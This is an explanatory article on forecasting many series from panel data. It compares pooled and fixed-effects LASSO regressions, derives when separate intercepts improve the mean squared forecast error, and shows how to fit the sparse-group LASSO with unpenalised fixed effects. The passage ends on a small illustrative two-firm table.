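# One intercept or many? Pooled and fixed-effects LASSO regressions for forecasting many series

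## The forecasting problem and the regressions to choose from

Panel data follow the same units, such as firms, regions or price categories, over several periods. To predict next period's value for every unit, a forecaster can treat the panel as one large sample, many small ones, or something in between. In practice, these approaches differ largely in how they handle the intercept, the part of a unit's usual level that the predictors do not explain. A single intercept is easy to estimate because it draws on every unit's data, but it is wrong for most units. Separate intercepts remove that error, but each is estimated from one unit's history, which may be short.

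Suppose an analyst has to forecast next quarter's earnings for 200 firms. For each firm she has 25 past quarters and 50 candidate predictors: interest rates, the firm's stock returns, last quarter's earnings, the tone of its news coverage and so on. These are round numbers, but a real exercise comes close to them. Babii, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Data Nowcasting*, predicted the price-earnings ratios of 210 US firms from 24 predictors, several of them monthly or daily series that enter with many lags. They used the first 25 quarters for the initial fit and the remaining 42 for testing. (Nowcasting means predicting the current quarter's figure before the firm publishes it. The regressions are the same as for forecasting.)

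### The model and three ways to fit it

The starting point is a linear model with a separate true intercept for each unit:

y_it = α_i + x_it'β + ε_it,  i = 1, …, N,  t = 1, …, T.

Here y_it is the outcome of firm i in quarter t, α_i is the firm's intercept, x_it holds its p predictors and β holds the p slopes. The term x_it'β is the sum of each predictor times its slope, and the error ε_it is whatever remains. In the example N = 200, T = 25 and p = 50, which makes NT = 5,000 observations. The subscript t on x_it refers to the quarter being forecast, and everything in x_it must be known before that quarter begins, so x_it can include last quarter's earnings, y_i,t−1. The intercept variance σ_α² measures how much the true α_i differ across firms, and the noise variance σ² is the variance of the errors within a firm.

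| Regression | Forecast for firm i | Parameters | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | α̂ + x_i,T+1'β̂ | 1 + p | 51 |
| Fixed-effects | α̂_i + x_i,T+1'β̂ | N + p | 250 |
| Individual | α̂_i + x_i,T+1'β̂_i | N(1 + p) | 10,200 |

The hats mark estimates. Individual regressions also drop the assumption of common slopes. This makes ordinary least squares unusable in the example, because 51 coefficients can fit 25 observations perfectly in infinitely many ways, with no basis in the data for choosing among them. The fixed-effects regression keeps the slopes common and lets only the intercepts differ across series. Babii, Ball and colleagues (2020) recommend it in *Machine Learning Panel Data Regressions with Heavy-tailed Dependent Data* as a good balance between the two extremes, provided the panel is long enough to offset the errors in the estimated intercepts. Most of what follows is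 about that condition.

### Splitting the forecast error

Forecasters usually judge accuracy by the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which is the expected value of (y_i,T+1 − ŷ_i,T+1)², averaged over the N units. To estimate it, a forecaster holds back the later periods, predicts each one from the data before it, and averages the squared errors. In the price-earnings exercise, Babii and colleagues refitted their regressions as the history grew, so the first forecast could draw on 25 quarters and the last on 66. They averaged the squared errors over the test quarters for each firm and then over firms.

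Write m_i = α_i + x_i,T+1'β for the forecast that someone who knew the true parameters would make. Then

E(y_i,T+1 − ŷ_i,T+1)² = σ² + (E[ŷ_i,T+1] − m_i)² + Var(ŷ_i,T+1).

The first term is noise that no forecast could remove. The second is squared bias, where bias is how far off the forecasts would be on average if the firm's history could be redrawn many times. The third is estimation variance, the scatter of those forecasts around their average. There are no cross-terms because next quarter's error is unrelated to the past data used in the estimates. Squared bias and variance add up to the excess MSFE, the only part that the choice of regression can change.

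Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, worked out this split between bias and variance exactly for pooled and individual slope estimates, leaving intercepts aside. Individual estimates are unbiased, and their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Pooled estimates have a variance of order 1/(NT), about 200 times smaller in a panel of 200 firms, but they add a squared bias that depends on how much the true slopes differ. The fixed-effects regression combines the two approaches by estimating its slopes from all NT observations and each intercept from the T observations of its own series.

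If the errors are uncorrelated and the predictors in the forecast quarter look like those of the past, the least-squares estimation variance averaged over firms is roughly σ² times the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With σ² = 1 and 200 firms, this is 51/5,000, or about 0.01, for the pooled regression and 250/5,000, or 0.05, for the fixed-effects regression. The separate intercepts add about 0.04, which is σ²/T = 1/25.

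Whether a separate intercept improves the forecast depends on the firm. Suppose the intercepts are unrelated to the predictors. If a firm's true intercept lies 0.3 above the common one, pooling gives its forecast a squared bias of 0.09, more than double the 0.04 from estimating a separate intercept. For a firm only 0.1 above, the squared bias is 0.01, so the common intercept gives the better forecast. A panel usually contains firms of both kinds, and averaging over them gives a break-even length, the T at which pooled and fixed-effects forecasts do equally well.

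The position of the predictors matters too. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, give a formula for individual regressions with a single strictly exogenous predictor (a term defined below). If the noise variance is the same for every unit, the estimation cost is

(σ²/T) × (1 + d²),

where d² is the average squared distance of the predictor from its own historical mean, in units of its historical variance. The 1 is the cost of the intercept and d² is the cost of the slope. In a quarter when the predictor sits at its usual value, a separate slope costs nothing. In a crisis quarter, with the predictor three standard deviations out, the slope costs nine times as much as the intercept. The intercept's share is there in every quarter.

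### Why a forecaster cannot discard the intercepts

Much of the standard advice on fixed effects comes from a different problem. An economist who wants to know what advertising does to earnings cares about one slope. For her the intercepts are an obstacle: if well-managed firms both advertise more and earn more, a regression with a common intercept credits advertising with the effect of good management. The usual remedy is the within transformation, which subtracts each firm's own time averages:

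y_it − ȳ_i = (x_it − x̄_i)'β + (ε_it − ε̄_i).

Since α_i does not change over time, it drops out, and the economist can estimate β from the demeaned data without estimating the intercepts. *Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025), a review of panel methods, likewise describes the "fixed effect" of the classic dynamic models as something the econometrician differences out.

A forecaster cannot stop there. The demeaned regression predicts how far a firm will be from its own average, and a forecast of earnings needs the level back. The fixed-effects estimate of the intercept is α̂_i = ȳ_i − x̄_i'β̂, so the forecast becomes

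ŷ_i,T+1 = ȳ_i + (x_i,T+1 − x̄_i)'β̂.

Any luck in the firm's 25 quarters enters ȳ_i and, through it, the forecast. Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Panel Data Forecasting*, stress that the intercept estimate relies on a large T and does not improve with a larger cross-section. With 20,000 firms instead of 200, β̂ would be extremely precise, but ȳ_i would still be an average of 25 numbers.

Until fairly recently, panel econometrics offered little on this point. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, observe that research on dynamic panels almost exclusively studied the common parameters and treated the unit-specific ones as a nuisance, although forecasts depend on them. They also point out that the highest estimated intercepts reflect both high true intercepts and good luck, so the highest estimates are too high on average and the lowest too low.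 This problem doesn't arise for researchers who only want to estimate β.

Differences between units' parameters are sometimes related to the units' predictors, as with the well-managed firms that advertise more. Econometricians call this correlated heterogeneity. It is the main reason to avoid a common intercept in a causal study, but it makes a common intercept less harmful in forecasting. The pooled slope on advertising mismeasures the effect of advertising, but it also carries information about management, so it recovers part of each firm's own intercept, which the regression left out. This is why the correlation enters with a minus sign in the formula that Pesaran and colleagues derive for the pooled forecast's error. So evidence that pooling distorts the slopes is a poor argument against pooled forecasts.

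### The LASSO in one coefficient

With 50 candidate predictors, least squares is rarely a good way to fit the slopes, whichever intercept one chooses. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) picks the coefficients that minimise half the average squared residual plus a penalty,

λ(|β_1| + |β_2| + … + |β_p|).

The tuning parameter λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. LASSO is the same as least squares at λ = 0, and every slope is zero once λ is large enough. Forecasters commonly choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data with different values of λ, measure the prediction errors on the rest, and keep the value with the smallest errors.

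The mechanism is easiest to see with one predictor, centred and scaled so that its average square is 1. Let b̃ be the least-squares slope. Apart from a constant, the LASSO then minimises ½(b − b̃)² + λ|b|. For positive b, the derivative of this expression is b − b̃ + λ, which is zero at b = b̃ − λ. If b̃ is positive but smaller than λ, that point is below zero and the minimum is at exactly b = 0. The same holds for negative slopes with the signs reversed. This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves the least-squares estimate towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.30, −0.50 becomes −0.30, and 0.15 becomes 0. With many correlated predictors there is no one-step formula, but a standard algorithm applies the same rule to one coefficient at a time, cycling through them until they stop changing.

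If the true slope is 0.50, the LASSO's estimate of 0.30 is biased. The LASSO introduces bias to reduce variance, as pooling does with intercepts.

The penalty reduces the number of non-zero slopes but, in its usual form, does not apply to the intercepts. Babii and colleagues leave the fixed effects unpenalised because they are typically not sparse, meaning that few of them are zero. They count a fitted regression's parameters as the number of non-zero slopes plus 1 for the pooled version or N for the fixed-effects version. The sparser the slopes, the larger the intercepts' share of this count. If 8 of the 50 slopes in the example are non-zero, the counts are 9 and 208.

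*A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) sets out the sparse-group LASSO, which adds a second penalty on the overall size of each group of coefficients. It can therefore drop a whole group at once as well as single coefficients inside it. In the earnings application, a group is the set of lags of one predictor, so the group penalty selects predictors and the LASSO penalty helps to shape the pattern of lags.

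### What the predictors may depend on

Strictly exogenous predictors are unrelated to past, present and future errors, so E[ε_it | x_i1, …, x_iT] = 0 for every t. Rainfall is a plausible example for a farming business, since a bad quarter for the business does not change the weather. Weakly exogenous predictors need only be unrelated to present and future errors, so E[ε_it | x_i1, …, x_it] = 0. Both conditions are stated for a given α_i, and many authors, including Bonhomme, call the weaker one sequential exogeneity. The weaker condition allows errors to affect later predictors. For example, a firm that has a disappointing quarter may cut its advertising in the next one, so that advertising in quarter 8 depends on the error in quarter 7.

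Lagged outcomes always fall in the weaker class. For example, earnings in quarter 7 contain that quarter's error and are also a predictor for quarter 8. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) note in *Linear Panel Data Models* that any regression with lagged outcomes violates strict exogeneity. Forecasters routinely use such lags, and the price-earnings regressions include them.

Weak exogeneity is enough to make α_i + x_i,T+1'β the right forecast if the parameters are known. Estimating them is harder because the within transformation subtracts x̄_i, the average over all periods, so every transformed observation includes later predictors, which can depend on earlier errors. The resulting bias in the slope estimates shrinks as T grows but can matter in a short panel. Some of the theory also requires more than weak exogeneity. The exact error decomposition of Kutta and colleagues assumes that predictors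 are independent of all the errors, whereas Pesaran and colleagues allow weakly exogenous predictors and obtain their results for large N.

### Different enough, and long enough

A statistical test can't settle the choice, because with many units it detects even trivial differences. Kutta and colleagues make this criticism of tests for equal slopes, which can discourage pooling where it would improve forecasts, and the same reasoning applies to intercepts. In the example, a test might decisively reject a common intercept when the typical firm's intercept is only 0.1 from the average, even though the pooled forecasts would still be more accurate.

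*Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) reports similar results from simulations, which compare LASSO regressions on artificial panels of 10 or 20 units and 35 or 100 periods. Pooled regressions did better than individual ones when the individual regressions overfitted short samples, but could do worse when unit-specific variation mattered. Liu and colleagues add that pooled forecasts do well when the differences between units are small and deteriorate quickly as those differences grow. A forecaster therefore has to find out whether the intercepts are different enough, and the series long enough, for separate estimates to improve the forecasts.

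## Working out whether separate intercepts pay

Without predictors, the choice is between two averages. The model is

y_it = α_i + ε_it,

where the intercepts have variance σ_α² across firms and the errors are independent, across firms and over time, with variance σ². The pooled forecast for every firm is the average of all NT observations. The fixed-effects forecast for firm i is ȳ_i, the average of that firm's own T observations.

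The firm's own average misses its true intercept by the average of T errors, which has variance σ²/T. The pooled forecast ignores the gap between the firm's intercept and the average one, and the overall average also contains a little noise. Averaged over the N firms, the excess MSFEs are

pooled: σ_α²(1 − 1/N) + σ²/(NT)

fixed-effects: σ²/T.

With many firms the pooled loss is close to σ_α², so the break-even length is

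T = σ²/σ_α².

If σ² = 1 and σ_α² = 0.1, the intercepts account for 0.1/1.1, or 9%, of the variance in the data, and separate intercepts need 10 periods to do as well as a common one. They would need only one period if the intercepts accounted for half the variance, and 99 if they accounted for 1%.

The rule also holds when N is small. The fixed-effects loss minus the pooled loss is exactly (1 − 1/N)(σ²/T − σ_α²), which has the same sign for 5 firms as for 5,000. Extra firms improve the pooled average because they add observations without adding a parameter, but in the fixed-effects regression each new firm's T observations come with another intercept to estimate from them.

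Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, study the same model with a common mean that the forecaster already knows. They first compare the pooled forecast, whose MSFE is σ_α² + σ², with one that repeats the unit's latest observation, whose MSFE is 2σ². The unit's own history therefore gives the lower MSFE if σ_α² exceeds σ², which is the rule above at T = 1. They also let both variances differ from unit to unit, so each unit has its own break-even length. Suppose half the firms have a noise variance of 0.5 and half 1.5, and all have σ_α² = 0.1. The average break-even length is still 10 periods, but it is 5 for the low-noise firms and 15 for the high-noise ones. At T = 10, separate intercepts improve the forecasts for the first group and worsen them for the second.

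Even with equal variances, pooled and separate intercepts can be equally accurate on average while pooling is better for most firms. Pooling gives a firm the better forecast if its intercept lies within σ/√T of the common one. At the break-even length, this distance is exactly one standard deviation of the intercepts, so if the intercepts are normally distributed, pooling is better for about 68% of firms. The other 32% lose enough from pooling to make the averages equal. At T = 25, separate intercepts are better on average (0.04 against 0.1), but pooling is still better for 47% of firms. Whether this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Giacomini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong target when a decision concerns one individual, such as the dismissal of a teacher, and they warn of a "tyranny of the majority" in methods that aim for it.

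### Predictors that stand in for the intercept

Now add one strictly exogenous predictor, say advertising, with a common slope β:

y_it = α_i + βx_it + ε_it.

Let ρ be the correlation between α_i and x_it over all firm-quarters. If well-managed firms advertise more, ρ is positive. In a large panel the pooled slope then settles at

β + ρσ_α/σ_x,

where σ_x is the standard deviation of advertising. The second part is the slope's bias, which gives the best linear guess of a firm's intercept from its advertising. A regression of the intercepts on advertising would explain a share ρ² of their variance, and the pooled regression in effect includes this regression, so the pooled loss falls to

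σ_α²(1 − ρ²).

The fixed-effects loss remains σ²/T, apart from a slope-estimation error that is negligible with many firms. The break-even length becomes σ²/[σ_α²(1 − ρ²)].

With σ_α² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7, the pooled loss is 0.051 and the break-even length is 19.6 periods, about twice as long as without the correlation. If the true effect of advertising is 0.2 and σ_x = 1, the pooled slope is 0.42. An analyst who replaced this slope with the correct 0.2 but kept the common intercept would raise the excess MSFE from 0.051 to 0.1. Correcting the slope helps only if she also gives each firm its own intercept and has enough history to estimate it.

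| T | Fixed-effects loss | Pooled loss, ρ = 0 | Pooled loss, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.051 |

These are excess MSFEs with σ² = 1, so the relative differences are smaller once the unavoidable noise is added back. At T = 5 and ρ = 0, the total MSFE is 1.2 with separate intercepts and 1.1 with a common one, a difference of 9%. At T = 40, separate intercepts lower the total by 7% if ρ = 0 and by 2.5% if ρ = 0.7. Near the break-even length, making the wrong choice raises the MSFE only slightly.

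The reduction in the pooled loss depends on ρ², so weak correlations hardly matter. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the loss, while one of 0.9 removes 81% and raises the break-even length to 53 periods. With several predictors, the R² from regressing the true intercepts on all of them replaces ρ². Using many predictors can therefore make the loss from a common intercept much smaller than you would expect from the raw spread of the intercepts.

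A predictor that varies a lot within each firm can absorb only part of the variation in the intercepts. Let r be the correlation between the intercepts and firms' long-run average advertising, and let s be the share of the variance in advertising that comes from lasting differences between firms. Advertising then absorbs a share ρ² = sr² of the intercept variance. When s = 0.5, half of that variance would remain even if average advertising predicted the intercepts perfectly, because the pooled regression treats a firm that always advertises heavily the same as one that does so for only one quarter.

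### When the biased slope stops helping

All this relies on the intercepts and predictors being related in the forecast period as they were in the past. Suppose that the correlation was ρ when the forecaster fitted the pooled regression but is now ρ′, with the variances unchanged. The pooled loss becomes

σ_α²(1 − 2ρρ′ + ρ²).

The biased slope therefore helps as long as the new correlation is more than half the old one. In the example, a fall from 0.7 to 0.35 cancels the benefit, and the loss returns to 0.1. If the correlation falls to zero, the loss rises to 0.149 and separate intercepts break even after about 7 periods.

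A shift in the predictor can do the same damage. If a tax break leads every firm to raise its advertising by one standard deviation, the pooled forecast rises as if management had also improved, although it has not. The loss rises from 0.051 to 0.1, and a shift of two standard deviations takes it to about 0.25. Neither episode harms the fixed-effects forecast, because its slope measures only the effect of advertising.

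The machine-learning literature on changing environments describes the same trade-off. As *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) explains, least squares gives the best squared-error performance on data like the training data. Causal parameters give conservative predictions on such data but remain reliable when someone intervenes on the predictors. *Anchor regression* (2018) proposes a compromise between ordinary least squares and two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating causal slopes using outside variables. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), the method can minimise the largest expected squared error over a set of possible shifts. It loses some accuracy when nothing shifts, so a forecaster who expects next quarter to resemble the last 25 has little reason to use it.

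A new firm has no history and therefore no ȳ_i, so the fixed-effects regression has to use the average intercept with the causal slope, which gives a loss of 0.1 in the example. The pooled regression has a lower loss, 0.051, provided the new firm comes from the same population as the old ones. Start-ups may not meet this condition. If they advertise heavily because nobody has heard of them, we can't infer anything about management from their advertising, and the pooled loss is 0.149. Pick and Timmermann discuss this "cold-start" problem, using the examples of a company going public and a newly launched app. One approach they describe is to group existing series into clusters and average the clusters' forecasts, with weights chosen for the new series.

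### The general results

So far only the intercepts have differed across firms. Pesaran and colleagues let all coefficients differ and derive the average MSFE of each type of forecast when N is large. The vector w_it contains a 1 for the intercept followed by the predictors, and θ_i contains firm i's intercept and slopes. Each firm's coefficients are θ_i = θ + η_i, where θ is the average over firms and η_i is firm i's deviation from it.

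Their Proposition 1 concerns individual regressions. The excess MSFE is h/T, and for strictly exogenous predictors

h = average over firms of σ_i² E[w_i,T+1' Q_i⁻¹ w_i,T+1].

Here σ_i² is the firm's noise variance and Q_i is the average of w_it w_it' over its history. The expectation extends the term 1 + d² from the earlier one-predictor formula to several predictors. In an ordinary quarter the expectation is roughly the number of coefficients, 1 + p, so the loss from estimation error is about (1 + p)σ²/T. The formula for h is longer when predictors are only weakly exogenous. Differences between firms don't matter in either case, because each firm has its own regression.

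Proposition 2 covers the pooled regression. Its excess MSFE is

Δ = average over firms of E[(η_i'w_i,T+1)²] − q̄'Q̄⁻¹q̄,

where q̄ is the average of E[w_it w_it'η_i] and Q̄ the average of E[w_it w_it']. The first term is the loss from giving every firm the average coefficients θ. The second is the part of this loss that the pooled regression wins back because the predictors are correlated with what it leaves out. The proof makes this concrete. Imagine a pooled regression of the missing part, η_i'w_it, on the predictors themselves. The first term of Δ is the total variation in the missing part, the second is the variation that the predictors explain, and Δ is the residual. A residual sum of squares cannot be negative, so the correlation can reduce the pooled loss but never turn it into a gain.

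The simple rule is the case where only the intercepts differ. Then η_i'w_it equals α_i − α, where α is the average intercept, and the first term is σ_α². With one centred predictor, the second term is the squared covariance between intercept and predictor divided by the predictor's variance, which equals ρ²σ_α². Subtracting the second term from the first gives σ_α²(1 − ρ²).

Proposition 2 gives the version of Δ to use in the formulas. In their later result on combining forecasts, Pesaran and colleagues give a shorter version, without the second term, for strictly exogenous predictors. They state it for correlated heterogeneity as well, but it would make the pooled loss σ_α² for every value of ρ, so it is safe to use only when coefficients and predictors are unrelated.

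For the fixed-effects regression the excess MSFE is

σ²/T + Δ_FE − 2c_FE,

with σ² now the average noise variance. The first term is the cost of the separate intercepts. Δ_FE has the same form as Δ but involves only the slopes, with each predictor measured from the firm's own average. It is the price of keeping the slopes common. The third term, c_FE, comes from links between past errors and later predictors. It is zero for strictly exogenous predictors and fades as T grows.

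| Forecast | Excess MSFE, large N | With only intercepts differing and strictly exogenous predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | h/T | about (1 + p)σ²/T in an ordinary quarter |
| Pooled | Δ | σ_α²(1 − ρ²), or σ_α²(1 − R²) with several predictors |
| Fixed-effects | σ²/T + Δ_FE − 2c_FE | σ²/T |

With strictly exogenous predictors, separate intercepts improve on a common one if σ²/T is smaller than Δ − Δ_FE. This difference can be larger than it would be if only the intercepts varied, because a firm's own average also reflects some of the differences in slopes. If a firm's slope is 0.1 above the common one and its predictor averages 5, its outcomes are on average 0.5 higher than they would be with the common slope. The fixed-effects regression includes this 0.5 in the firm's intercept, so the slope difference causes errors only when the predictor moves away from 5.

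Δ does not contain 1/T or 1/N, so the pooled loss remains however much data the forecaster collects. More data bring the pooled coefficients closer to the best common values, but those are still wrong for most firms. Pesaran and colleagues express the comparison with individual regressions as a percentage of the individual MSFE:

(Δ − h/T)/(σ² + h/T).

With one predictor unrelated to the intercepts, Δ = 0.1 and T = 10, h/T is about 0.2, and pooling lowers the MSFE by about 8%. As T grows, the estimation error disappears and the expression tends to Δ/σ², so pooling eventually raises the MSFE by 10%. The fixed-effects regression's loss also stays above zero as T grows if slopes differ, but otherwise it goes to zero.

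These results leave out terms of order 1/√N, which reflect chance in the particular firms and quarter. With normal errors, 200 firms, T = 20 and ρ = 0, the expected gap between the two losses is 0.05, but the gap in any one quarter has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the better specification can easily have the higher loss in a single quarter. Proposition 1 also requires each firm's history to be comfortably longer than its list of coefficients, so it doesn't apply to 50 predictors and 25 quarters.

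### Why the current predictors can change the ranking

The losses in the earlier table are averages over quarters. In any one quarter, the pooled loss depends on the predictors' values, even when all firms share the same slope. Much of the pooled slope's usefulness comes from the link between heavy advertising and good management. That link helps most when each firm's advertising is at its own usual level. If a firm temporarily doubles its advertising, the pooled forecast rises as if management had also improved, and so it overshoots.

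To put numbers on it, keep σ_α² = 0.1, ρ = 0.7 and σ_x = 1, and suppose that 70% of the variance in advertising comes from lasting differences between firms. Let k be the distance of each firm's current advertising from its own average, in standard deviations of its ordinary quarterly movements. The pooled loss is then

0.036 + 0.015k².

The pooled forecast's loss is 0.036 at k = 0, 0.051 at k = 1 and 0.095 at k = 2. With a common slope and many firms, the fixed-effects loss is σ²/T at any distance, which is 0.05 for T = 20. The pooled forecast is therefore clearly better in a calm quarter, the two are nearly level at one standard deviation, and the fixed-effects forecast has about half the pooled forecast's loss at two. The break-even length falls from about 28 periods to 11 as k rises from 0 to 2. Simulations by Pesaran and colleagues show a similar reversal at T = 50.

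If the slopes also differ across firms, the accuracy of every method depends on how far a firm's predictors are from their own averages. At those averages, the fixed-effects and individual regressions both forecast ȳ_i, whatever their slopes. Farther away, the fixed-effects forecast is less accurate because it uses the wrong slope for the firm, and the individual forecast is less accurate because its slope is badly estimated.

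The second term of Δ is based on the assumption that the predictors in the forecast quarter resemble those of the past, so Proposition 2 is a guide to ordinary quarters. For a crisis quarter, a forecaster has to redo the calculation with that quarter's predictor values, as in the example above.

### What the rule assumes

Pesaran and colleagues assume that the predictors are stationary (their averages and covariances don't change over time) and that a firm's errors are unrelated from one period to the next. When the second assumption fails, separate intercepts usually do better than the rule predicts. If good quarters tend to follow good quarters, a firm's recent average reflects some of its current run of good or bad quarters as well as its permanent level. Suppose there are no predictors, σ² = 1, T = 5, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 one quarter apart, 0.25 two quarters apart, and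 so on. The fixed-effects MSFE then exceeds σ² by only 0.06, compared with 0.2 for independent errors. Adding lagged outcomes uses this persistence more directly.

Separate intercepts also help less if the intercepts drift over time. Suppose that each firm's intercept takes a small random step every quarter, with a variance of 0.002. With 40 quarters of history, the fixed-effects loss rises from 0.025 to 0.053, because much of ȳ_i comes from quarters when the firm's intercept was different. The T in the rule should therefore be the length of the stable stretch, not of the full series. Giacomini and colleagues note that forecasters working with macroeconomic panels face the short-panel problem even with long series if they use short estimation windows to cope with changing parameters. They give the example of forecasting banks' revenues after a change in regulation.

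The simple rule assumes that all firms share the same slopes, an assumption the general formulas relax through Δ_FE. It also assumes that firms are independent. Pesaran and colleagues need the dependence between units to be weak so that averages over firms settle down as N grows. A recession that hits every firm at once violates this condition, and the noise in the pooled average then no longer shrinks with 1/N. But the shock adds the same error to both forecasts, because it enters the overall average and each firm's own average equally. It therefore cancels from the comparison, and only firm-specific noise counts towards the break-even length. If half of a noise variance of 1 is common to all firms and σ_α² = 0.1, separate intercepts break even after 5 periods instead of 10. An analyst who used the total noise variance in the rule would keep a common intercept for too long.

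## Fitting the LASSO with a common intercept or separate ones

The break-even rule assumes the slopes are known, which is nearly true with one predictor and thousands of observations. With 50 candidate predictors, a forecaster needs a penalty, and the choice between a common intercept and separate ones then affects the estimated slopes as well as the firms' levels. With the same λ, the coefficient on advertising can be zero in one regression and nonzero in the other.

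### The two objectives

Babii and colleagues fit both regressions with the sparse-group LASSO. In the fixed-effects version, they choose intercepts a_1, …, a_N and slopes b to minimise

(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − a_i − x_it'b)² + 2λΩ(b),

with the penalty

Ω(b) = γ(|b_1| + … + |b_p|) + (1 − γ) Σ_G ‖b_G‖.

The vector b_G holds the coefficients of group G, and its length ‖b_G‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weight γ ranges from 0, which leaves only the group penalty, to 1, which leaves only the LASSO penalty. Halving the whole expression gives the earlier form, half the average squared residual plus a penalty, so λ means the same as before.

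If the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to a mean square of 1, the solution takes two steps. The first soft-thresholds every coefficient in the group by γλ. The second shortens the resulting vector by (1 − γ)λ, or drops the group if the vector's length is less than that. With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, both steps subtract 0.2. A group with least-squares coefficients (0.50, 0.25, 0.10) becomes (0.30, 0.05, 0) after the first step and about (0.10, 0.02, 0) after the second. A group with (0.30, 0.30, 0.10) becomes (0.10, 0.10, 0), which has length 0.14, so the second step drops it.

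The N intercepts do not appear in Ω, because they are rarely sparse. Sparse intercepts, as Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Inference in High Dimensional Panel Models with an Application to Gun Control*, point out, would mean that only a few units differ from a common level. (Penalties that shrink the intercepts towards a common value are a separate option, covered later.)

For the pooled version, Babii and colleagues minimise

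(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − a − x_it'b)² + 2λΩ(a, b).

The published pooled formula penalises the intercept as well as the slopes, which is unusual. According to *Ridge Regularization* (2020), the intercept is usually left unpenalised, which in a linear model can be done by centring the outcome and predictors first. Striaukas (2022) also penalises only the slopes when writing the pooled objective in *ic.panel.sglfit*, part of the documentation for midasml, an R package for these regressions.

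With centred predictors, penalising the intercept moves it towards zero by λ. If average earnings are 3 and λ = 0.2, the intercept is 2.8 and forecasts are 0.2 too low on average. That adds 0.04 to the MSFE, as much as separate intercepts add at T = 25 with σ² = 1. A comparison of the two regressions could then favour separate intercepts only because the analyst penalised the common one. Centring the outcome avoids the problem, and the pooled LASSO below has an unpenalised intercept.

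### Removing the intercepts and putting them back

The fixed-effects objective has N + p unknowns, 250 in the running example, but the penalised search only has to cover the p slopes:

1. For each firm, average the outcome and every predictor over the T quarters of the estimation sample. Call the averages ȳ_i and x̄_i.
2. Subtract them: ÿ_it = y_it − ȳ_i and ẍ_it = x_it − x̄_i.
3. Run the sparse-group LASSO of ÿ_it on ẍ_it over all NT observations, without an intercept. This gives β̂.
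4. Recover each firm's intercept as α̂_i = ȳ_i − x̄_i'β̂.
5. Forecast with the original, undemeaned predictors: ŷ_i,T+1 = α̂_i + x_i,T+1'β̂.

The averages in step 1 must exclude the quarters the analyst wants to predict, so she has to recompute them each time the estimation sample changes.

The first-order conditions explain why this gives the same answer as estimating everything jointly. Take the plain LASSO. Setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives

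Σ_t (y_it − a_i − x_it'b) = 0, so a_i = ȳ_i − x̄_i'b.

There is no penalty term in this condition because Ω does not contain a_i. The condition for slope j is

(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t x_itj (y_it − a_i − x_it'b) = λz_j,

where z_j is the sign of b_j if the slope is non-zero and some number between −1 and 1 if it is zero. Now substitute the solution for a_i. The residual becomes ÿ_it − ẍ_it'b, which sums to zero over each firm's quarters. Subtracting the constant x̄_ij from x_itj therefore changes nothing, and the condition turns into

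(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t ẍ_itj (ÿ_it − ẍ_it'b) = λz_j.

This is the first-order condition of a LASSO on the demeaned data. The objective is convex, so any b that satisfies this condition solves both problems. The group penalty changes only the right-hand side, so the same argument applies.

Yamada (2017), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for the lasso and the ridge regression*, proves the general result that an analyst can project out any unpenalised predictors before fitting, as in least squares. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, a guide to their Stata programs, note that their fixed-effects option is equivalent to adding an unpenalised dummy variable for each unit, but is faster and more accurate. Babii and colleagues add that generalised least squares on first differences gives the same slopes if the penalty is the same. Ordinary least squares on first differences generally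 does not when T exceeds 2.

All of this requires the intercepts to be unpenalised. If the penalty included a_i, the first condition would have an extra term and the formula in step 4 would be wrong.

### Which predictors the within transformation weakens

With one predictor, the LASSO keeps it if its covariance with the outcome is larger than λ in absolute value. In the pooled regression, this covariance has two parts:

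- the within part, the average of ẍ_it ÿ_it, which measures whether a firm's earnings are above their usual level when its advertising is;
- the between part, the average over firms of (x̄_i − x̄)(ȳ_i − ȳ), which measures whether firms that usually advertise more also usually earn more. (x̄ and ȳ are averages over the whole panel.)

The fixed-effects LASSO uses only the within part.

Demeaning turns a predictor that is constant over time, such as a firm's industry or founding year, into a column of zeros, so its slope is zero for any λ > 0. Software that rescales the demeaned columns may also divide by zero. The predictor's effect on earnings is still in α̂_i, but the analyst now estimates it separately for each firm, from that firm's T quarters. The pooled regression can estimate an industry effect from all the firms in the industry.

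Interest rates are at the opposite extreme. They are the same for every firm in a given quarter, so they have no between-firm variation, and in a balanced panel their covariance with earnings is identical in both regressions. When an interest rate is the only predictor, both regressions give it the same slope. Most firm-level predictors lie between these two extremes, and slow-moving ones, such as the number of employees, lose most of their variance in the within transformation.

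The following made-up panel has two firms and four quarters.

| Quarter | Advertising, firm A | Earnings, firm A | Advertising, firm B | Earnings, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

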